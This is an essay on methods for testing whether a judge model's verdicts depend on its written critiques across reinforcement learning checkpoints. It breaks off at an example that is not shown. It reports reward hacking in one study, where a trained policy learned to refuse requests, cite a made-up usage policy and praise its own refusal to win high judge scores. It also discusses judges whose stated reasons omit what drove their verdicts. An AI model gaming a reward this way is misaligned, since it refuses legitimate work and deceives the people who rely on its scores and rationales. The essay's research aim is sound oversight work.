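# Testing whether a judge model's verdicts still depend on its written critiques as reinforcement learning proceeds

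## What it means for a verdict to depend on a critique

A judge model is a language model that compares two responses to a prompt and chooses the better one. Most judges write about the responses before choosing. This text, including any thinking text, is the judge's critique, and the final choice is its verdict. In an example from *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), the prompt asks for the numbers 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. Response 1 is "9.9, 9.11, 9.01" and Response 2 is "The answer is 9.11, 9.9, 9.01". The paper's judge writes that Response 2 has better formatting but a wrong answer, because 9.9 is larger than 9.11, and chooses Response 1. A weaker judge praises Response 2's formatting and accuracy and chooses it.

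Developers use judges to evaluate models and to train them. In evaluation, a benchmark such as AlpacaEval reports how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of a baseline. In training, reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a preference signal for far more responses than people can label, and a judge can supply it. A judge used this way is also called a generative reward model. An older kind of reward model, the classifier, outputs only a score, which gives a person nothing to check. A judge's critique is supposed to give them the reasons for its verdict. But the critique explains the verdict only if the verdict in some way came from it, and the reinforcement learning that now trains many judges usually rewards the verdict alone.

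### Training on the verdict alone

A verdict-only reward depends on whether the verdict matches a label and ignores the content of the critique. The label says which response a person preferred, or which one the developers constructed to be better. In one training step the judge reads a comparison and produces several independent samples, each of them a critique followed by a verdict. A sample earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. The training algorithm then measures each sample against its group. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice, sample *i* with reward r_i gets the advantage

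A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Training makes samples with a positive advantage more probable and samples with a negative one less so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of five verdicts are right. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right sample gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22.

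*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GRPO in which every token of a sample has the same advantage. A silly sentence in a critique therefore gains probability along with the sensible ones when the verdict is right. If all five verdicts are right, however, no sample beats the average, and the judge learns nothing from the comparison, even if one critique is careful and another is nonsense.

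*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of a full training recipe. It trained judges from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses. About 17,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. For these, a language model produced the worse response by distorting the user's instruction and answering the distorted version. The other 5,000 prompts were mathematics problems, where the worse response had a wrong final answer. The judge is instructed to set out its criteria, compare the responses in detail and write a reference answer where one would help, and then to name the better response. It is sampled five times per prompt, and each sample gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

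Whitehouse and colleagues also varied this reward. A penalty for wrong verdicts and a bonus for putting the reasoning between the right tags brought no overall gain. Rewarding the judge only when it was right with the two responses in either order reduced position bias. On one benchmark, the 8B judge was correct in both orders on 43.9% of comparisons, up from 39.1%. Think-J's reinforcement learning recipe adds a format penalty and a term for how strongly the judge prefers its choice. None of these terms depends on the critique's claims about the responses.

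The recipe raised the 8B model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgements, from 69.5% to 85.7%. Whitehouse and colleagues credit habits that the judge picked up in its thinking text, such as outlining criteria and re-checking answers. That is plausible, but benchmark accuracy measures only verdicts, and the judge could also have improved by getting better at reading the two responses, without its verdicts depending on the critique.

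### Two routes to the same verdict

When the judge generates its verdict, its context contains the prompt, the two responses and the critique. The comparison can therefore influence the verdict by two causal routes. It can act through the critique, as when the judge writes that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 and that sentence tips the choice to Response 1. It can also act directly, when the model's internal processing of the two lists already favours Response 1 and would do so whatever the critique contained. Both routes can operate at once, and the order of the text does not reveal how much each contributes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this point in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* about models that reason before they answer a question, writing that "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one".

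A judge's direct verdict is the one it gives when it writes no critique. It gives a rough idea of what the straight route can do alone. The estimate is rough because a judge that could have reached the answer without writing may still follow its critique once it has written one. Huang and colleagues offer some precedent for a strong straight route, remarking, with a citation to earlier work, that the critiques some developers feed into scalar reward models "hardly influence the final prediction". Those critiques mostly came from other, stronger models, so the remark does not directly apply to a judge that writes its own.

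The reward is blind to the difference, and a little algebra shows why. Write x for the comparison, c for a critique and v* for the verdict that matches the label. The judge's chance of being right is

P(v* | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(v* | x, c).

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that the expected verdict-only reward is the left-hand side averaged over the training comparisons. They worry that judges with equal reward may justify the same right verdict with critiques of very different quality. The formula supports a second worry, that the last factor, which describes how the verdict varies with the critique, can also change while the sum stays the same.

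Suppose two judges grade the sorting problem, again with invented numbers. Each writes a sound critique 80% of the time and a mistaken one, claiming that 9.11 is the largest number, 20% of the time. Judge A always follows its critique. Judge B picks Response 1 with probability 0.8 after either critique. A's expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and B's is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8. If both judges are given the mistaken critique and continue from it to a verdict, A never picks Response 1, while B still picks it 80% of the time.

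Even if both routes earn equal reward at one moment, training can change the dependence, because the two routes will not always agree. Suppose that on some comparisons the judge's direct reading is more reliable than its critiques. Samples whose verdict overrides a bad critique then earn 1, samples that follow the bad critique earn 0, and GRPO strengthens the overriding, so dependence falls. On a comparison that the model cannot judge correctly by direct reading, such as one that requires counting characters, samples that count in writing and base the verdict on that count will tend to earn the reward, so dependence rises. Where both routes lead to the same verdict, the reward favors neither, so dependence may hold steady or drift as a side effect of what the judge learns elsewhere. A real training set presumably contains all of these cases, and I see no way to tell from the reward formula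 alone which will dominate.

### Load-bearing critiques

A critique is load-bearing if its content causally affects the verdict while the comparison stays the same. The definition refers to an intervention: keep the prompt and the two responses, put different text where the critique stood, and take the verdict again. For a verdict v and two critiques c and c′, the size of the effect is

P(v | x, do(c)) − P(v | x, do(c′)),

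where do(c) means that an experimenter placed c in the context instead of waiting for the judge to write it. If v is Response 1, c the sound critique and c′ the mistaken one, the effect is 1 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B. Most real cases will lie in between. A critique that moves the probability of a verdict from 0.6 to 0.9 bears some load, even though the likelier verdict is the same both times. The effect also has to come from the content. A verdict that changes merely because the text got shorter is a different finding, which is why the tests need control edits.

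Lanham and colleagues edited a 175-billion-parameter dialogue model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions and recorded whether its answer changed. They call reasoning post-hoc when the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. They also warn that reasoning that isn't post-hoc can still misdescribe how the model got its answer.

One formal definition of "faithful" is close to the opposite of load-bearing. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, start from the condition that, given the evidence in the texts, the explanation makes no difference to the distribution of decisions. Judge B meets that condition and Judge A violates it. Because the condition is hard to verify, they instead vary cues that are not evidence, such as a label identifying the kind of system that wrote a summary, and check whether the ranking and the explanation stay stable. They therefore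 intervene on the input and treat the explanation as one of the outcomes, whereas a test of load-bearing intervenes on the critique itself.

### Correctness, consistency and disclosure

A verdict can depend on a critique that is wrong. If a judge writes that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and picks Response 2 for that reason, its verdict depends on a false statement. A verdict can also be right when the reasons are poor. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the human experts read as characters. The experts preferred Response B and listed four points, among them that Response A left out the product's name and broke the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose B. Three of the experts' four points appeared in o3's reasons and none in o3-mini's, which praised B for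 its emoji and for announcing that its ads were under 100 characters. A reward based only on the verdict would be the same for both models. For this reason *R-Align* (2026), another proposal for training judges, withholds the reward when a correct label comes with a flawed analysis. The example does not show that o3-mini's verdict was independent of its reasons, since the emoji may have led it to choose B. Wang and colleagues also report that agreement with human reasons declined under outcome-only training, but that finding concerns the quality of critiques and does not establish whether verdicts depend on them.

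A critique and a verdict are consistent if the two texts agree. A judge that writes "Response 2 has the numbers in the wrong order" and then picks Response 2 is inconsistent, and Sun and colleagues treat such conflicts as a risk to anyone who relies on the stated rationale. Their remedy includes a score for whether the verified claims in a critique suffice to support its verdict. A high score is desirable, but a critique can receive one without affecting the verdict. A judge may lean towards Response 1 from the start, and that leaning may produce both a critique that favours Response 1 and a verdict for it. The two texts will then always agree, but replacing the critique will not change the verdict.

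Disclosure concerns whether the critique names what actually caused the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of responses and swapped them. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were reversed. For Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing, the shift was 71 points. Neither model's written reasons mentioned the date. A verdict can still depend on a critique that omits the original cause. A judge might see the recent date, write that the newer response "feels more current", and then base its verdict on that sentence, so that the date affects the verdict through the critique. But the prompt in this experiment asked for the selected response and a reason, apparently in that order, and a reason written after the verdict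 cannot have caused it.

### Why a user of the judge would care

The practical stakes are clearest when a judge trains another model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models as judges to agree with a gold standard, the larger open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They then used the judges' scores as reward for training other models, called policies. Judges that scored without first writing out their reasoning led to reward hacking: the policies ended with nearly the highest possible score from the judge that trained them, while their score from the gold standard collapsed. Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges scored well with both their judge and the gold standard. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request, cite a usage policy it had made up, and append a favourable review of its own refusal.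 The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, where the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, against 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

In one case from Liu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b's thinking text presents the invented policy as real, describes the refusal as correct and gives the top score of 9. If the score depends on the thinking text, correcting the sentence about the policy should lower it, and training the judge to write better critiques is a sensible repair. If the score comes directly from the response, that training may produce a judge that writes better text but gives the same rewards.

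Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show whether a judge's verdicts depend on its critiques. Liu and colleagues trained some reasoning judges by reinforcement learning only, without first teaching them to imitate the gold standard's thinking text. At 4B, the two versions agreed with the gold standard almost equally well, at 85.1 and 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. But policies trained with the judges that had skipped imitation showed the same reward hacking as policies trained with judges that don't think at all. Longer thinking also helped, since 8B judges that averaged 43 tokens of thinking produced more reward hacking than judges that averaged about 200. The better judges' scores may have rested on their thinking text, but these comparisons can't establish that. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning also changes the weights that produce a verdict directly, without going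 through the critique. And the comparisons vary how a judge learned and how much it writes, but don't alter the content of a finished critique.

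## Preparing checkpoints, comparisons and verdict readings

Every test of a critique yields a flip rate, the share of comparisons whose verdict changes when an experimenter edits the critique. A flip rate of 20% is hard to interpret on its own, because the same judge might have changed 10% of its verdicts on a second run with no edit, or the software might have recorded a verdict before the judge reached one. Either problem can grow or shrink during training and be mistaken for a change in how much verdicts depend on critiques. No published study appears to have run these tests across a judge's training checkpoints, so advice on setting them up has to draw on studies of judges tested at a single checkpoint and of models that solve mathematics problems.

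### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the judge at a given training step. The series should begin at step 0, just before reinforcement learning, because the judge's verdicts may already depend little on its critiques. Judges start reinforcement learning from different kinds of model. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one 7B judge from an ordinary instruction-following model and another from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge. The RM-R1 judges among their baselines were trained to imitate another model's reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. For judges like these, the model from before the imitation stage is worth testing too, since imitation may also change how much verdicts depend on critiques.

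In the J4R run, the average reward rose steadily over the first quarter of training and more slowly after that, so evenly spaced checkpoints would miss much of the early change. For a run of 400 steps, one might save steps 0, 10, 20, 40, 70, 100, 200, 300 and 400. The late checkpoints still matter because the judge's accuracy on two benchmarks kept improving through the run, and its outputs were nearly 50% longer by the end.

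It helps to plot each result against both training step and reward. Steps show when a change happened, while reward allows runs that learn at different speeds to be compared at similar levels of progress. Reward alone would bunch the later checkpoints together once it levels off. Total reward can also mislead when it includes points for formatting. J4R's judge earned 1 for a right verdict, plus 0.5 for correct formatting or minus 0.5 for incorrect formatting, so learning the format raised the reward as much as correcting a wrong verdict. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a better axis than total reward.

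### Comparisons

The comparisons should come from outside the training set and stay the same for the whole run. A judge that has trained on a comparison may have learned which response wins, which would make its direct verdict look stronger than it would on new material. ReasoningJudgeBench, built by Xu and colleagues, is a useful example. For each question with a known answer, they sampled 20 responses, mostly from GPT-4o, and paired a right one with a wrong one of similar length, so the label doesn't depend on taste and length reveals little about it. But 289 of the 1,483 pairs use questions from ReClor, a reading-comprehension dataset that also supplied training questions for J4R. Pairs like these are held out but very similar in kind to the training data, so their results should be plotted separately.

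The judge should see each comparison in both response orders. Xu and colleagues found that as tasks get harder, judges, including those trained by reinforcement learning, more often change their choice when the two responses swap places. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the 32B RM-R1 judge chose the same response in both orders on 66% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Training also affects this rate. Ordinary GRPO raised it from 69% to 76% for CompassJudger-7B, and a variant that computes the advantage jointly over both orders raised it to 81%. An experimenter who tested only one order could mistake such a shift for a change in how the judge uses its critique. A critique refers to the responses by label, so one written for the first order is wrong for the second. The simplest solution is to have the judge write a new critique for each order, test each separately and average the results.

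Comparisons should also be grouped by difficulty, because a judge may rely on its critique for hard comparisons but not for easy ones. One measure of difficulty is the share of correct verdicts in repeated samples at step 0. The groups should then stay fixed, or comparisons will move into the easy group as the judge improves.

The second division, which matters more for interpreting the curves, is whether the judge's direct verdict matches its verdict after the critique. If they match, deleting the whole critique can't flip the verdict, noise aside, and milder edits have to overcome the judge's direct preference for the same verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deletion or heavy editing flips 80% of the comparisons where the two verdicts disagree and 5% of those where they agree. If they disagree on 30% of comparisons at step 0, the overall flip rate is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05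 = 27.5%. If they later disagree on only 12%, the overall rate falls to 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 14%, although the rate within each group hasn't changed. The growing agreement is an important result, since it may mean that the judge has learned to reach the same verdicts without writing. But it is a different result from a judge that disregards its critique when the two verdicts conflict, so a report needs both the size of each group and the flip rate within it. It should assign comparisons to groups using separate samples from those that measure the flips, so that noise in one doesn't affect the other.

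An instruction may be enough to get a direct verdict from an ordinary judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares judges that explain first with judges strictly instructed to give only the decision. Direct verdicts are harder to get from models that always think before answering. In *SLMJury* (2026), such models used up a 10-token budget on reasoning and never reached a verdict. An experimenter can insert an empty thinking section, but the judge's training may not have included one, and that alone could make its direct verdict worse. The group where the verdicts agree will probably be large in any case, because a guess matches half the time and prompted judges often do well without writing. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that skipped the reasoning were more accurate in 30 of 40 settings that scored responses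 singly or in pairs and read the judgement as a probability-weighted average.

### Reading the verdict

The verdict reading closest to the training setup lets the judge continue writing after the edited critique, then parses the verdict from its text. This is slow, and the judge may correct an inserted error in the extra text before deciding. It also records only which side won. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of the probabilities behind it.

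A forced reading appends a fixed prefix to the critique, such as "Verdict: Response", and takes whichever label, A or B, is the more probable next token. The margin uses the same two probabilities but keeps the size of the difference:

m = log p(A) − log p(B).

A positive margin m favours A, and A's share of the probability on the two labels is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). If an edit moves the margin from 4 to 1, that share falls from 98% to 73%, so the verdict is still A but with much less support.

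Margins also help separate a judge's preference for a response from its preference for a position. Let m₁ be the margin in favour of a response when it comes first and m₂ the margin in its favour when it comes second. If coming first adds the same amount to either response's margin, the judge's preference for the response is (m₁ + m₂)/2 and its bias towards the first position is (m₁ − m₂)/2. A judge with m₁ = 3 and m₂ = −1 picks whichever response comes first, but it still prefers this response by 1, with a position bias of 2.

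Forced readings and margins are unreliable when the judge wasn't about to give a verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked five open-weight judges of up to 8 billion parameters to reply with a single character, showing each pair in both orders. They compared a forced reading of the first token with the verdict the judge reached when it could write freely. The three Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model. Across 924 such cases, the forced verdict changed with the order of the responses 89.7% of the time, against 47.5% for the written verdict. In 827 of the 829 forced reversals, the forced reading picked whichever response came first. Accuracy barely changed in most conditions, so an accuracy check would have missed the problem. The evidence for this effect comes only from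 the Qwen3 judges, because the other two model families almost always began with a verdict.

A judge whose critique stops halfway is in a similar position, so this is a serious hazard for these tests. Suppose the judge originally preferred the same response in both orders, and the forced reading after an edit always returns the first position. The verdict then flips in one order but not the other, so the flip rate is 50% whatever the edit contained, which would look like strong dependence on the critique. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the judge would have led with a verdict. They mention prefixes as a plausible remedy but did not test them. With a prefix, the probability that the judge assigns to it can serve the same purpose as that rate. When a judge did open with a verdict, it then reasoned its way to the other one on 0% to 5.5% of pairs.

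Reading the verdict late causes the opposite problem. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a separate study of judges that check claims against evidence, gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning before its verdict. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998, which puts the margin over any rival above 10. The judge had already stated its choice in prose, and the verdict token only copied it. A margin measured at that point is little evidence of how the judge chose, and editing an earlier sentence may hardly change it, even if that sentence was important when the judge wrote the critique.

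A sensible compromise is to remove the stated conclusion from the critique, read the margin after a fixed prefix, and also collect sampled verdicts on a subset at every checkpoint. If the two readings disagree more often as training goes on, the sampled verdicts are safer to rely on.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is how often the verdict flips when the judge gives it again after the same, unedited critique. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most likely token, doesn't guarantee a floor of zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran gemini-2.5-pro ten times at temperature 0 on each of 50 comparisons. On average, two runs on the same comparison disagreed 6.4% of the time. The ten verdicts were unanimous for 40 comparisons, and disagreement averaged 32.2% on the other ten. If a judge chooses A with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability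 2p(1 − p), so a judge with an 80–20 split would disagree with itself at roughly that rate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% self-consistency for a judge at temperature 1.0.

Close calls produce most of the noise, so each group of comparisons and each checkpoint needs its own noise floor. For example, if the flip rate falls from 25% to 12% during training while the floor falls from 15% to 2%, the judge has become more decisive, but the flip rate still exceeds the floor by 10 points.

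The published figures come from runs that repeated the whole judgement, including the reasoning. The floor will usually be lower when the critique is fixed and the verdict is forced, and it will be close to zero if the verdict only copies a choice already stated. So the experimenter has to read verdicts the same way when measuring the floor as in the test itself. If the judge can continue writing after an edited critique, it must also be able to continue after an unedited one. *Jagged Judges* (2026) adds a harsher check, appending a random 64-character string to the system prompt to see whether a meaningless change alters the verdict. Edits inside the critique need similar controls, such as replacing the removed text with filler of the same length.

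A judge that gives the same verdict on repeated runs may still change it when the responses are reordered. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), single runs of Qwen 3 8B matched its majority verdict on 98.7% of JudgeBench items, but swapping the responses changed its verdict on 36.7%.

### Sentences that name the winner

In real critiques, the judge often names the winner before the verdict line. One of J4R's published examples concerns a competition problem whose answer is 70. Response A finds only one of the two valid number bases and answers 21. While explaining this mistake, the judge writes that Response B "is more accurate". In another example, the last sentence of the critique says much the same about Response A. If an experimenter puts an error into the explanation but leaves such a sentence unchanged, the judge can take its verdict directly from that sentence. The flip rate will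 then be low even if the judge originally reached its conclusion through the explanation.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a strong version of this effect in mathematics. The models read a grade-school problem and a worked solution ending in a line like "The answer is 24", then gave their own answer. Garcia corrupted the first, middle or last third of the solution with changes such as swapping plus for minus or adding one to numbers. Corrupting the last third cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%, while corrupting either of the other thirds did not lower it. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept the reasoning, the same corruption of the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a drop one-nineteenth as large. This suggests that most of the original drop depended on the answer line rather than on computation in the last steps.

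Garcia then kept every step correct and changed only the answer line. The 3B model gave the wrong answer from that line on 63% of problems. In the reverse case, with corrupted steps and a correct last line, it was right 95% of the time. Without any solution to read it solved only 6%, so it clearly used the text it was given, but mostly the last line. The share of wrong answers followed varies with model size:

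| Model | Accuracy with a correct last line | Followed a wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 1% |

The decline with size is somewhat confounded by wording, because the first three models faced a more forceful wrong line than Phi-4 and the 32B model did. Under the milder version, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line 59% of the time, still far more often than Phi-4 (30%) or the 32B model (1%). Position also mattered. The 7B model followed the wrong answer only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header before the problem.

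None of these models was judging responses, and a judge can reread the two responses, while a model solving a problem can't look up the answer. Still, J4R's judges have 7 billion parameters and the smaller J1 judge has 8 billion, well inside the range where Garcia found the effect. The effect also appeared when the 3B model read its own solutions, where it followed 69% of wrong last lines. The same model did seem to need its steps while writing them. It gave the right answer on 2% of problems when stopped after one step, compared with 56% after a full solution. A model can therefore depend on its reasoning when it writes and mostly on the conclusion when it reads the finished text.

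For a judge, this means removing the sentences that name the winner before making any other edit. A keyword search will catch "Response B is better", and a language model can look for subtler cases. Some cases will remain arguable. "Response A misses the second base" is a reason, but "Response A therefore gives an incorrect final answer" is close to a verdict. It seems best to run the tests once with only the explicit statements removed and once with these near-verdicts removed too.

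The removal can itself change the verdict. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a neutral sentence, Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 61% to 27% before any corruption. A different placeholder, a statement that the model would verify the computation, led Phi-3-mini to flip the sign of 58 out of 100 answers. Experimenters should therefore preferably leave the gap empty, and should take a new verdict after the removal and count flips from that one.

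The experimenter should also test the winner's name separately, by keeping the explanation and changing only which response the critique names as the winner. The experimenter then combines this change with a sound or a corrupted explanation, as Garcia did with steps and answer lines. If the verdict follows the name and ignores the explanation, it does depend on the critique's text, but a user can learn little from the critique's reasons about where the verdict came from.

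### What to hold constant

Four things should stay the same at every checkpoint:

- The prompt template, down to the verdict labels. In *JudgeSense* (2026), rewording the same request reduced agreement on all four tasks across 25 judges. Xu and colleagues measured CompassJudger-7B at 34.4% on JudgeBench with the benchmark's own scripts and at 45.7% with their own implementation, a bigger gap than the 7.7 points that their training added. Merely changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B led with a verdict from 51% to 68%, as Villuri and colleagues report.
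- The decoding settings, which include the temperature, token limit, thinking mode and serving software. Xu's fact-checking study sent the same prompts to gpt-oss-120b through two providers, with greedy decoding both times, and the verdicts differed on 22.2% of claims. The token limit should suit the longest critiques in the run, or it will cut off late checkpoints more often than early ones.
- The parser, with a fixed rule for missing and contradictory verdicts. Villuri and colleagues gave judges a second, longer attempt when no verdict had appeared. This settled 95% of the open cases for Qwen3-8B and 54% for Qwen3-1.7B. If failures vary like this between checkpoints, each point on the curve will silently leave out different comparisons, so the failure rate belongs next to the flip rate.
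- The editing model, meaning the language model that writes the inserted errors and rewordings, along with its instructions. It should be one fixed version and never the checkpoint under test, whose edits would change as it trains. The amount of editing needs a rule too, because one altered sentence is a smaller share of the text once critiques have grown by half.

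## Cutting the critique short

Deleting the end of a critique is the simplest edit because it requires no replacement text. If a judge gives the same verdict after the first quarter of its critique as after all of it, the last three quarters did not decide which response won. Lanham and colleagues used this idea in a test called early answering, which they built for a model that reasons about multiple-choice questions. With some changes, the test also works for judges.

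### The early-answering test

One of their questions, from a set of algebra problems called AQuA, states that 30% of a people called Huhulians own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. It asks what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The model's reasoning has four sentences. The first two repeat the facts, the third multiplies them to get 7.2%, and the fourth names choice (D). The test has five steps:

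1. Sample the model's reasoning, append a fixed question asking for the single most likely answer, and read the answer from the probabilities of the answer letters.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences.
3. Cut it after each sentence, starting with no sentences at all. The Huhulian example gives five versions, with zero to four sentences.
4. Put each version where the full reasoning stood and ask the same question again.
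5. Over many samples, record how often the answer after each cut matches the answer after the full text.

Agreement plotted against the share of text kept gives a curve that ends at 1, and the area over the curve turns it into one number. If a_0, …, a_n is the agreement at cuts that keep the shares f_0 = 0, …, f_n = 1 of the text, the trapezoid rule gives

area = Σ (f_{i+1} − f_i) · [1 − (a_i + a_{i+1})/2].

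A model whose answer is always fixed before it writes has an area of 0. The area is larger when the answer keeps changing until late in the text. Because samples differ in length, Lanham and colleagues calculated an area for each number of sentences, then averaged the areas, weighting each by the share of samples with that length.

They ran the test on eight tasks, with 100 samples per question. The samples averaged four sentences.

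| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
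| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the last three tasks. The area was largely unrelated to the gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, which has the second-largest area, reasoning changed many answers but improved accuracy by only one point. Similarly, a judge may base many of its verdicts on its critiques even if it is equally accurate without them.

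### Later results on reasoning models

The 2023 results come from one model that wrote a few sentences per question, but newer reasoning models can write thousands of tokens. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut short the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems on which its full reasoning averaged about 2,400 tokens. They kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of the reasoning and added a sentence stating that the model had enough information and starting its final answer. Of the problems it had originally solved, the model still solved over 90% with the first 75% of its reasoning, about 75% with the first 50%, and nearly 50% with the first 25%.

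Han and colleagues conclude that the early part of the reasoning contains most of what the model needs. That seems right for many of the problems, but about half of the solved ones needed reasoning from after the first quarter. Their measure also differs from agreement because it leaves out the problems that the model first got wrong, some of which it got right after a cut. Without a cut at 0%, it's unclear how many of the surviving answers needed any reasoning.

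Difficulty probably explains part of the variation. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that when a model was forced to answer early in its reasoning, its answer often matched its final choice on MMLU, but less often on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper argues that reasoning is more informative when the model reaches its answer through step-by-step computation.

Agreement does not have to rise steadily. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested whether reasoning models take "some" to mean "some but not all". EXAONE-Deep accepted that reading in 61.5% of cases when interrupted after 128 tokens, but in only 17.9% at the end of its thinking. An average curve can hide such reversals, so it helps to record how often each answer switches and how much text follows the last switch. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks both.

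For a judge that compares two responses, no published study appears to trace such a curve even at a single checkpoint.

### Adapting the test to a judge

As with every other edit, the experimenter first removes the sentences that name the winner and collects a new reference verdict. The experimenter then cuts the critique by following the steps above, with two differences in how to collect critiques and verdicts.

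The original critiques have to be complete, because cut-off outputs can distort the results. In the first experiment in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), which allowed 1,024 tokens per answer, thinking seemed to make a model commit to a wrong answer less often. But in 31 of the 35 thinking samples with no recorded answer, the limit had cut the model off mid-thinking. With 4,096 tokens, no sample was cut off and the apparent benefit disappeared. A token limit that is too low could also cut off a late checkpoint's critiques.

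The judge also has to give its verdict straight after the cut, even though it was not about to decide, because it may rewrite the missing part if it can keep writing. The experimenter can at least close the thinking section properly and use the same prefix at every cut, including 100%. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) stopped seven reasoning models after a fixed number of tokens and found that the method of extracting the answer matters. With 1,500 tokens of reasoning, forcing the model to answer gave 71.7% accuracy, while a separate decision model that read the same kind of unfinished text reached 75.8%. Some of the flips after a cut may therefore come from the interruption, even though the remaining text supports the original verdict.

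#### The ceiling with two verdicts

A random guess matches the final answer 20% of the time with five options and 50% of the time with two verdicts. If agreement stays at chance when 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the text remains, and reaches 1 only with the full text, the area is 0.70 with five options and 0.4375 with two. AQuA's area of 0.44 is therefore about the highest that can be expected for a judge, and a judge with an area of 0.20 depends on its text more than a model with the same area on AQuA. Dividing each area by its value at chance (0.70 or 0.4375) makes the two roughly comparable, provided that the cuts fall at the same places.

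The area could exceed the two-verdict ceiling of 0.4375 if a judge's early verdicts were systematically the opposite of its final ones, because agreement would then fall below half. Chance agreement can also be higher than 50%, which lowers the area. If a judge picks the first response 70% of the time both with and without its critique, unrelated verdicts will match on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of comparisons. Noise in sampled verdicts raises the area. With a noise floor of 6%, the curve ends at 0.94, and the same noise at every cut adds as much as 0.06 to the area.

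#### One-sided cuts

Many critiques discuss response A first and response B second, so a cut at 50% leaves only the review of A. Suppose the first half of a critique lists two small faults in A and the second half describes a serious error in B. The full critique favours A, but the first half only criticises A. A judge that relies on its critique may well choose B after the cut, which would make agreement at 50% lower than at 0%.

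Such a swing is good evidence that the text affects the verdict, but it makes checkpoints harder to compare because training can change the order in which the judge writes things. If a judge moves from reviewing A and then B to comparing both on each criterion, its critiques become more balanced when cut early and the area shrinks, though each sentence may matter as much as before. The area could grow if the judge learns to begin with a list of criteria, as the J1 prompt requires, because the first quarter of its critique might then contain nothing about either response, and agreement would not rise until later.

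One remedy is to shorten the discussion of each response by the same proportion. A fixed labelling model marks each sentence as about A, B or both, and a 50% cut keeps the first half of each group. This can garble a critique that moves back and forth between the responses, so researchers should report results from the ordinary cut too. Testing both response orders prevents the same response from always coming first, but each individual cut remains just as one-sided.

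#### Longer critiques

Cutting by percentage also makes the area sensitive to length. Suppose the third sentence always decides the verdict, and the judge's critiques grow from four sentences to twelve because it adds remarks at the end. The deciding sentence now comes a quarter of the way through instead of three quarters, so the area falls to a third of its former value, even though the verdict depends on that sentence exactly as before. Plotting agreement against the number of sentences or tokens kept, as well as the percentage, would show that the fall comes from the added length.

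### An example with two checkpoints

Take an invented judge tested early and late in training, with these rates of agreement:

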